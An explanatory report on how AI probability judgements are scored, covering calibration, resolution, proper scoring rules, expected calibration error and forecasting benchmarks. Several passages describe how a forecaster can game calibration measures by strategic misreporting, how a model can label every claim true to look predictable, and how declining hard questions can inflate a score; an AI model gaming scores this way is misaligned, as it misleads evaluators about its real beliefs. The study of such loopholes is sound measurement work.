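# Scoring AI probability judgements by outcomes, belief updates and mutual prediction

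## Probability judgements, calibration and three kinds of score

A probability judgement is a number between 0 and 1 that a system gives for a claim being true or an event happening. Weather services publish them every day. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce one for almost any question that fits into a sentence, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, whether a conference should accept a paper, or whether an argument about animal rights holds up. A question's outcome, or ground truth, is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A question is settled when its outcome is known.

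A single probability judgement is hard to prove wrong, because a model that gave rain a 70% chance may have been right even if the day stayed dry. Researchers therefore score many judgements together. Some methods compare the probabilities with outcomes, some with the model's own earlier probabilities, and some with other answers from the same model or from different models.

### Calibration and resolution

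Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% are true. Resolution is how much a forecaster's probabilities differ between events that happen and events that do not.

A made-up example shows the difference between the two. It has 100 settled questions, and the events happened in 15 of the first 50 and 35 of the second 50. Five forecasters, A to E, each gave one probability for all the questions in the first group and one for all the questions in the second. They did this twice, giving a first estimate straight away and a final estimate after reasoning or new evidence.

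| Forecaster | First estimate (first group / second group) | Final estimate (first group / second group) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| D | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| E | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

A is calibrated, since 15 out of 50 is 30% and 35 out of 50 is 70%. E is also calibrated, because E gave all 100 events a probability of 0.5 and half of them happened. But E's forecasts have no resolution, so they are useless to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. C sorts the questions into the same two groups as A and so has the same resolution, but C is not calibrated, because events that C put at 10% happened 30% of the time. B starts with A's probabilities and moves to more extreme ones. D starts with C's probabilities and ends with A's.

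Meteorologists drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to language models. Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005), in *The Attributes of Forecast Systems*, call calibration "reliability" and treat it as independent of resolution. A service that forecasts the long-run average every day is perfectly reliable but has no resolution, like E. They also imagine a system that forecasts heavy snow before every rainy day and light snow before every dry one. Its resolution is high, and people who know the code can use it to plan, but those who take the forecasts literally may be harmed.

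Miscalibration is easy to correct by replacing each forecast with the frequency at which events followed it in the past. For C, this means reading 0.1 as 0.3. No similar correction works for E, whose forecasts are all the same. The correction requires a long record, and a forecaster and a world that keep behaving as before, as Toth and colleagues point out. It is therefore poorly suited to a language model that its developer replaces every few months.

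C's forecasts may also look more impressive than A's because they are closer to 0 and 1. The online verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calls this sharpness and treats it as a property of the forecasts alone, so a forecaster can be sharp and still be wrong.

Some recent tests of AI forecasters report calibration and resolution separately. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does so for forecasts on prediction markets, where people bet on events. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, explains that this is useful in practice because an agent can distinguish likely from unlikely events better than the market does and still fail to beat it, since its miscalibration cancels the advantage.

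Calibration is reported less often outside forecasting. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no figure for calibration. They argue that if two models are each right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong is preferable. That is true, but it is an argument for resolution as much as for calibration, because a model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is no lower on the answers it gets wrong.

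### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it. Many experiments ask for the probability that the model's own answer is correct, which researchers call the model's confidence. A typical prompt requests a best guess and the probability that it is right. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the stated probabilities are mostly between 80% and 100%, mostly multiples of 5, and often too high. The form of the request can also affect calibration. When experimenters asked GPT-4 for four candidate answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, its calibration improved on two question sets and got worse on a third.

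A model also computes probabilities that it does not state. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For a true-or-false claim, they can compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" directly.

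*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to combine the two approaches by reading the token probabilities of the stated number itself. When the model's text reaches "0." in a confidence statement, the experimenter takes the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow and rescales them to add up to 1. Each digit d stands for the middle of its range, d/10 + 0.05, and the confidence is the average of these midpoints, weighted by probability. If the digit 7 has probability 0.6 and the digit 8 has 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79.

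Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer, so they are not a direct reading of a model's confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness mark fixed, and measured the token probability of that same answer in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence.

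Changing the context also raised the chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one from 0.568 to 0.757. The figure for stated probabilities stayed at 0.702, so the context determined which source looked better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, the better source switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of these models are small, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones of up to 72 billion parameters. A claim that token probabilities are better or worse calibrated than stated ones therefore means little without the prompt. In the same experiments, when Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

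A model's confidence can also be estimated from how often it repeats an answer. If it gives the same answer in nine runs out of ten, its confidence in that answer can be taken as 90%. Kim and Kang cite one earlier comparison in which this method worked better than using the model's stated number.

In the remaining method, a second model reads what the first one wrote and assigns a probability. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Martingale Score* because they trusted neither stated confidence nor token probabilities. Their judge, usually GPT-4o, receives a question and a list of reasoning steps and fills in a probability for each step. It records its first estimate in an empty entry at the top of the list. This gives a series of probabilities for a single chain of reasoning, which a study of changing beliefs needs.

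As a check, they compared GPT-4o's numbers with those of two human evaluators, on 20 and 18 problems, and three other models. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.72 for the humans and between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models. This agreement is decent, but it doesn't show that the numbers measure only what the reasoning conveys. The judge is prompted to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the numbers also reflect its existing view of the question. That view probably influences the first estimate most, since no text accompanies it.

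### Questions without outcomes

Probabilities can be checked against outcomes only when the outcomes are known, and for many questions they are not. A question about 2040 will settle long after the model that forecast it has gone out of use. Many questions settled years ago, but their answers may be in the model's training text. He and colleagues therefore wanted questions that settled after a model's knowledge cut-off. For example, a model with training data up to August 2024 cannot simply recall who won the American presidential election that November. This leaves only questions that settled in the short period between the cut-off and the day of the test.

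No later event shows who was right about a value question. He et al. took their value questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions they hold strongly and invite others to argue against them.

Research judgements lie somewhere in between. An experimenter can treat a conference's decision to accept or reject a paper as the outcome, but that decision is itself a fallible judgement. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, two committees independently judged the same papers, and their decisions correlated at only 0.58. Philosophy, and research that mostly consists of finding the right concepts, usually lack even a fallible decision of this kind. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, remarks that truth is easy to pin down in mathematics, but that the ability to seek it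 matters more in other fields.

People could supply the missing labels, as they do for much of AI training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that this stops working once a task is too hard for people to judge. In one of their tests, five annotators tried to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. They were right 60% of the time, while a model using labels it had generated itself was right 80% of the time, so scoring the model against the annotators' labels would have counted some of its correct answers as wrong.

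### Three kinds of score

The oldest kind of score compares probabilities with outcomes. The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the two. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. When enough questions have been settled, comparing probabilities with outcomes is the most direct test of how good a forecaster's probabilities were.

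A second kind of score measures changes of belief and does not require outcomes. It is based on the martingale property, which says that a rational forecaster's expected change of belief, given the present belief, is zero. If B, at 0.7, could foresee that an hour of thought would take it to 0.8, it would already have reason to be at 0.8 now. New evidence can move a belief a long way, but the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction. He and colleagues turned this property into the martingale score, M, which is the slope from regressing the changes on the first estimates. A positive M is a sign of belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further towards the side one already favoured. C's estimates never change, so a test of this kind does not detect that they are badly off.

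Mutual prediction, the remaining family, measures how well some answers predict others, and it has two branches. Mutual predictability compares one model's answers to different questions. Wen and colleagues compute how probable each answer is, according to the model, given all the others. Peer prediction compares different models' answers to the same question. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), an "expert" model predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another model's answer, and the comparison shows how much that other answer helped. Both branches rest on the hope that true and informative answers predict one another better than false or empty ones. They often do, but answers can also predict one another because they share an error, which their agreement can't reveal. A model can also make its answers very easy to predict by labelling every claim "true", so Wen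 and colleagues had to add a rule to close this loophole.

TruthSeekingGym, an open-source framework for testing and training language models, includes all three approaches. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, the January 2026 post that introduced it, describes it as an early beta and lists six metrics, with the question each is meant to answer. Ground-truth accuracy measures whether the model reaches correct conclusions. The martingale metric measures whether the model's changes of belief can be predicted from its first beliefs; if they can, the model is probably biased. Mutual predictability measures whether knowing some of a model's answers helps to predict its answers to other questions. A separate, fixed model makes these predictions, and the answers may be free text, whereas Wen and colleagues used simple labels and had the model predict its own. Peer prediction is not one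 of the six metrics.

The other three metrics have less to do with probabilities. One measures whether reasoning gets worse once the user has voiced an opinion, and another has a judge look for originality, curiosity and a willingness to challenge assumptions. The last, "world-in-the-loop", measures whether a model's claims help a second model predict facts about the world, such as the results of web searches. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the companion study to the framework, found that this last metric failed. Different predictor models agreed little about which responses were useful, and the scores did not correlate with LMArena's public ranking of models. The study also found that training a model on one measure seldom improved it on another, which is a good reason to keep the metrics separate.

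## How scoring rules reward accurate probabilities

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. For both the Brier score and the log score, as defined here, lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, the Brier score is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not.

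Both rules date from the early 1950s. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting probabilities they didn't believe.

### Why honest reporting scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

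p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects the best score from reporting the honest belief. A misreport worsens the expected score by the square of its distance from that belief. Statisticians call a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

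The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is lowest at q = p.

Absolute error, the distance between q and y, is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is a straight line in q, so expected error is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, concludes that the forecaster should report 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. Someone who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Among the five forecasters in the worked example, the overconfident C ranks first on absolute error at 0.34, followed by B at 0.38. A, whose probabilities were exactly right, ranks behind both at 0.42.

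The same flaw appears if the score is the probability given to the correct answer and higher scores are better. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The honest forecast is about 17%, which earns 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80 on average.

Propriety matters even if a language model has no motive to misreport, because proper scores also penalise honest mistakes. If the true chance of an event is p and the model honestly reports q, its expected Brier score is worse by (q − p)² than if it had reported p. Using a score as a training reward also gives the model an incentive to report whatever the score favours.

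### Murphy's decomposition

If a forecaster gives the same probability f to a group of events and a share o of them happen, the average Brier score for the group is (f − o)² + o(1 − o), which is the formula above with f for q and o for p. The first term is the squared gap between forecast and frequency. The second is the spread of outcomes within the group, which the forecaster cannot reduce by choosing a different number for the group. Averaging each term over all groups, weighted by size, gives what *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) calls the calibration score and the refinement score.

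The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the second part again in 1973. Let b be the share of all the events that happened. The total spread of outcomes, b(1 − b), is the average spread within groups plus the average of (o − b)², the spread between groups. Substituting this gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the average of (f − o)², resolution is the average of (o − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Despite its name, a high reliability term is bad.

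In the worked example, half the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.25 for everyone. A, B, C and D sorted the questions into groups with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7. Both frequencies are 0.2 away from the overall frequency of 0.5, so each forecaster's resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The final estimates score as follows.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
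|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

D's second look improved its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, while B's made its score slightly worse, from 0.21 to 0.22.

C and E have the same Brier score for different reasons. C's miscalibration cancels the whole benefit of its resolution, while E has no miscalibration and no resolution. A user can correct C's forecasts into A's but can't improve E's that way, and the Brier score alone doesn't show which to keep.

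The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. On a set where 10% of the events happen, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, far better than A's 0.21, despite showing no ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of questions.

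Meteorologists often address this with a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. With E as the reference, A's skill is 0.04 / 0.25, or 16%. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy showed that for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

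The way a site averages its scores can also make a proper scoring rule reward inaccurate probabilities. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. Some questions, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, can settle early only as a yes. If the average stopped on the day of settling, forecasters could gain by saying nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. Metaculus therefore includes the remaining days up to the planned closing date in the average, with a score of zero.

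### Why the log score separates C from E

C has a much worse log score than E, 0.765 against 0.693, because C was confidently wrong on 30% of the questions.

When C gives its favoured side 90% and E says 50%, C's Brier penalty is 0.81 for a mistake and 0.01 for a success, while E's is 0.25 either way. C therefore does 0.56 worse than E on each mistake and 0.24 better on each success. Over 30 mistakes and 70 successes, C's losses and gains both total 16.8, so the two forecasters tie. On the log score, C's penalty is 1.61 higher than E's for each mistake but only 0.59 lower for each success, so C does worse over the same 100 forecasts. A forecaster who always gives its favoured side 90% beats one who always says 50% if it is wrong less than 30% of the time on the Brier score, or less than about 27% on the log score.

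The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1, while the log score has no upper limit. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that then fails to happen adds about 0.02 to the Brier score and 2.3 to the log score. If the event does happen, the same move improves the log score by 0.009. A single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes a forecaster's average log score infinite, however good their other forecasts were. Metaculus, which uses the log score, avoids this by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

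Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. All proper rules agree that the true probabilities score best, but they weigh departures from the truth differently, so no single ranking is correct. The choice of rule should depend on what the forecasts are for. If someone will risk a lot on a forecast of 99.9%, the log score's heavy penalty for confident errors is appropriate. The Brier score is safer when a few careless, extreme forecasts should not decide the whole comparison.

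### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration separately from resolution. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes the usual way to draw one. The researcher divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, computes how often the event happened when the forecast fell in each bin, and plots that frequency against the bin's midpoint. Many researchers instead plot it against the average forecast in the bin. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. C's points are at (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.7), on a line flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfidence. E's diagram has a single point, in the middle.

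Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average absolute gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. ECE is 0 for A, D and E, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. Papers sometimes equate ECE with Murphy's reliability term, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) does, but that term squares the gaps, so its value for C is 0.04.

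ECE and the Brier score can easily rank forecasters differently. In the same paper's benchmark of language models, prices from a prediction market had a better Brier score than four of the five highlighted models but a worse ECE than all five.

ECE depends heavily on the size of the bins. If they are too wide, errors in opposite directions cancel. When all of C's forecasts go in a single bin, the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5, so C's ECE is 0. If the bins are too narrow, each contains only a few questions and the frequencies are mostly luck. In the extreme case, each forecast has its own bin, where the frequency can only be 0 or 1. If E changed its hundred forecasts of 0.5 by tiny, different amounts, and the researcher grouped only identical forecasts, E's ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.5.

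Changing the number of bins used to compute expected calibration error (ECE) can reverse the ranking of real systems. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of one small image classifier, trained on different amounts of the same data, in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. When they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed. An ECE reported without its number of bins and sample size is therefore weak evidence of which of two models is better calibrated.

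### How a forecaster can look calibrated by misreporting

Even with sensible bins, random variation tends to give a lower ECE to forecasters who distinguish less between events. Suppose the chances in the worked example really are 30% and 70%, and A and E forecast a fresh set of 100 questions. The observed frequencies will differ slightly from the chances. A has 50 questions in each group and should expect an ECE of about 0.05. E puts all 100 in one group, where random variation averages out more, and should expect about 0.04. A can therefore expect to look worse calibrated than E despite giving the exact chance of every event, and would have a lower expected ECE if it forecast 50% every time.

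Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give a starker example in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. The true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, so a forecaster who reports them honestly almost never repeats a number. If only identical forecasts share a bin, the honest forecaster's ECE is at least one third however many questions there are. The ECE of a forecaster who always says 50% shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. Even a forecaster who always says slightly more than 50%, and so is miscalibrated, has a lower ECE than the honest one.

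A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected error by reporting the true chances. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues introduced this idea in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) and found that the existing measures were all far from truthful. Proper scoring rules are truthful by definition, but they measure more than calibration. As the sample grows, a calibration measure should approach zero for a calibrated forecaster (completeness) and stay away from zero for a miscalibrated one (soundness). A's Brier score stays near 0.21 however many questions A answers.

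One measure may not be able to have all three properties. If outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who predicts every outcome perfectly. A forecaster halfway between them, who says 25% before each 0 and 75% before each 1, is closer to the truth than the first but badly miscalibrated. As forecasts move from 50% towards the outcomes, a proper score improves steadily, but a calibration measure must get worse before it improves.

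Hartline and colleagues nevertheless found a truthful measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), for forecasts made in one batch about independent events. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a cut point between 0 and 1, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each group, squares the two sums, adds them together and divides by the square of the number of questions. ATB is the average of this result over all possible cut points.

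The method works because the variances of independent outcomes add up. For an honest forecaster, the expected squared sum in a bin is the sum of p(1 − p) over its questions, so the total is the same however the forecasts are binned. Ordinary binned errors divide by the size of each bin, so a forecaster can improve its score by pooling every forecast in one bin. On the fresh set of 100 questions, A and E both have an expected ATB of 0.0021, so E now looks as good as A rather than better. C's expected ATB is about 0.018.

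Lu and colleagues extended the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. They also corrected the common test that uses only a model's confidence in its top answer. That test is not truthful, even when it uses a truthful measure of error, because the model can change which answer counts as its top one. The correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions. In their image experiments, the truthful measures ranked classifiers in broadly the same order with 5 bins as with 2,000.

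Independence is a strong assumption for forecasts of world events. Yang and colleagues took 72,136 yes-or-no questions from only 1,367 events. Many outcomes within an event are linked; for example, only one team can win a championship.

Forecasts made one after another are harder still, because the forecaster can use later questions to offset bad luck on earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence in blocks of three, in which the first outcome is a coin flip, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, but the share of coin flips that come up 1 will differ slightly from 50% by chance. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin flip. If the coin comes up 1, it says 50% again for the second outcome, which it knows will be 0. If the coin comes up 0, it says 50% for the third outcome, which it knows will be 1. Exactly half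 of its 50% forecasts come true, so its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.167 against 0.083 for the honest forecaster.

Some of this temptation remains under any complete and sound calibration measure. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that such a measure cannot be exactly truthful when forecasts are made in sequence, even if the events are independent. The reason is easiest to see for measures that ignore the order of the questions. Suppose a forecaster predicts n fair coin flips, followed by n events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, every coin comes up 0. If the forecaster then honestly reports 100% for the certain events, its record will contain n forecasts of 50% for events that all failed to happen. If it reports 50% for the certain events too, half of the events it gave a 50% chance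 will happen, and its record will look perfectly calibrated. A measure that rewards records for looking calibrated must therefore give the dishonest forecasts a better score.

Such histories become exponentially rare as the sequence grows, so a measure can still be almost truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues built one that scores a random subset of the questions, so the forecaster cannot know which past errors it would need to offset. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's score is at worst a fixed multiple of the best possible score. Gokul and colleagues brought that multiple very close to 1 by ignoring small errors that chance would produce and adding a lightly weighted Brier score. This probably solves the problem of misreporting for practical purposes.

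Calibration measures based on the losses of people who act on the forecasts have a related weakness. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), they can encourage a forecaster to hedge against future uncertainty, whereas older measures encouraged it to compensate for past mistakes.

### Calibration without knowledge

A truthful measure stops a forecaster from gaining by misreporting, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still become calibrated. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who may choose its numbers partly at random can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, on any sequence of events. The randomness is essential because it keeps an opponent from predicting each forecast. An opponent who could do so could make the day dry whenever the forecast chance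 of rain was 50% or more and wet whenever it was less, and every forecast would be badly off.

Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result seemed so implausible. It was published seven years after the first report. Hart's own short proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides the weather. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could announce each day's chance of rain, rounded to one of N values, and over enough days the frequency of rain would match the forecasts. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player in a finite game has a good reply to each of the opponent's randomised strategies, the player also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them. So the forecaster can stay calibrated without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart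 shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 10%.

The forecaster in this proof learns each outcome before making its next forecast. A language model that answers a batch of questions without this feedback cannot use the method. It can still be roughly calibrated if it has an estimate of how often such questions end in a yes and gives that frequency every time, as E does. Scoring only calibration therefore doesn't reward a model for finding out anything about individual questions, and a model that has such information may have to leave it out of its forecasts to improve its score.

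Foster and Hart conclude that expertise should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. They also show that a forecaster can become calibrated without losing its expertise. The simplest procedure is to apply the correction by past frequencies that would turn C into A, and to update it after every outcome. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) studies the same goal for other proper scores.

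Stricter tests have the same problem. *Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true chances, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass it too. Other researchers found that passing this way may take an enormous amount of computation, so the theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds.

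A proper score is not enough to judge a single forecaster either, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events were. A's 0.21 is as good as possible if the chances really were 30% and 70%, but poor if a better-informed forecaster could have identified which 15 events in the first group would happen. If a second forecaster answers the same questions, the tester can compare their average scores without knowing how predictable the events were, and the lower score is evidence of better probabilities.

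## Scoring AI forecasts against real events

To score an AI system against real events, a tester has to choose questions, decide what the system may know, find out what happened, and compare the score with a baseline. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes these steps in detail for FABench, a benchmark for AI agents that do their own research before they forecast.

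### From question to score

A usable question names the source that will decide it, so nobody can dispute the outcome later. One FABench question is whether the first official estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The deciding source is the Office for National Statistics' release of 13 August. The threshold comes from a fixed rule applied to earlier figures, which stops the question writer from choosing one with the outcome in mind. The first release of FABench has 287 questions. AI agents wrote 254, and the other 33 come from Polymarket, a prediction market.

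The tester then fixes a forecast date, which is 1 July 2026 for the whole FABench set. Forecasters may use only material published before that date. The second quarter had ended by then, but the growth figure was not yet public, so the question was still a fair test.

Testers differ most in what they let a model look up. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a September 2026 study of 3,000 Polymarket questions, gave models only the question, so they had to work from memory. Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, gives every model the same news and market prices, which isolates how well a model uses evidence. FABench agents search for themselves, so their scores also depend on how thoroughly they search. Models that read more pages per question gained more from searching (a rank correlation of 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one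 page per question and came fourth once all the models could search.

The next step is to collect a probability for every question. Models sometimes don't give one, and the rule for missing answers can affect the ranking. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of FABench's political questions, and Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. Under this rule, a model can improve its score by declining hard questions. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with expert human forecasters, enters 50% for each missing forecast, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's scores.

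Finally, the tester looks up the outcomes, discards questions that turned out to be ambiguous, and applies a scoring rule. FABench and ForecastBench convert the Brier score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In the worked example, A scores 54.2 and B scores 53.1.

### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, models forecast events that have not happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak. But the tester may wait months for a result, and models that join at different times answer different questions. In a backtest, the model forecasts settled questions as if it were an earlier date. The tester can score the forecasts immediately and repeat the test after every change to the system, but the answers already exist and can reach the model.

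To keep a model from recalling outcomes, the tester needs to know when the model's training data ends, but developers don't publish that date for five of the eight models that searched in FABench. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the models without search. The best scored 55 on the Brier Index, far lower than a model that had memorized the outcomes would score.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* treats questions that settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to all its models. But it says Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, so that model could have learned some of the outcomes. This probably made little difference, since Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ends in March 2025, had the best score.

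Search can also reveal the answer. A search engine's date filter is unreliable because an old address may now show an updated page, and an old article may have this week's headlines beside it. The order of the results can also leak information, because some pages became prominent only after the event. FABench combines an archive of pages captured before the forecast date with a live search, in which a second model screens each page. That model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A stricter review of 3,087 pages found later information in only 14 of those the model had let through. The archive can't leak in this way, and it alone produced about four fifths of the improvement from searching, so leaks don't explain most of that improvement.

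The screening model receives neither the question nor its answer. This matters because a filter with access to the answers removes good evidence and leaves bad evidence in place. Wang and colleagues give the example of such a filter in Agentic Time Machine, another backtest. It blocked a legitimate prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was right.

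The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Some benchmarks generate questions from news articles that report the outcome. In one of them, OpenForesight, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing. Another benchmark, Hindcast, includes only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, so its questions are unusually easy for anyone who reads Reddit. FABench has the problem too, since its question writers could see the outcomes of some questions in the first release.

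Keeping only settled questions can also distort a backtest. If a question asks whether a product will launch by 31 December, usually the only way it can settle by September is as a yes. A set compiled in September therefore includes questions about products that have already launched but omits those still open, many of which will end in a no. Wang and colleagues excluded only 7 of their 292 written candidate questions because they were unsettled, so the distortion is probably small in that part of FABench.

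### Baselines and paired comparisons

Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, because some sets are easier than others. Wang and colleagues also ran their method on 300 Polymarket questions dated to March 2026. Without search, the model GLM 5.3 scored 60.4 on those and 53.2 on the July set, but the March questions were easier. Only 22% of them resolved yes, against 62% in July, and a forecaster who used each set's yes rate as the probability for every question in it would have scored 58.4 in March and 51.5 in July. GLM 5.3 beat this base-rate forecast by about 2 points each time.

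The base rate is a weak baseline, but not every model in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* beat it. On the newer questions, the base rate had a Brier score of 0.216 (lower is better), and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller and older model, scored 0.210, which is statistically no better than the base rate, and its 7B version was significantly worse, at 0.234. These scores measure accuracy. The paper separates calibration from resolution in an appendix, and none of its main conclusions is about calibration.

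A market price is a more demanding baseline. It reflects what traders knew at the time, so it also adjusts for how predictable each event was. Yang and colleagues recommend it because an event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost certain a few hours before. In their data, several models were more accurate than the market when the event was far off, but market prices adjusted to late news faster and became more accurate than the models. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude forecasts from the last three hours, when accuracy depends mostly on having the latest news.

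The best way to compare two forecasters on the same questions is usually by paired difference. The tester subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each question and averages the results, which cancels out difficulties common to both. Using this method, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1, by 0.009, while the larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024. A newer model is not always a better forecaster, at least without access to news. The models also tended to do badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 between their squared errors.

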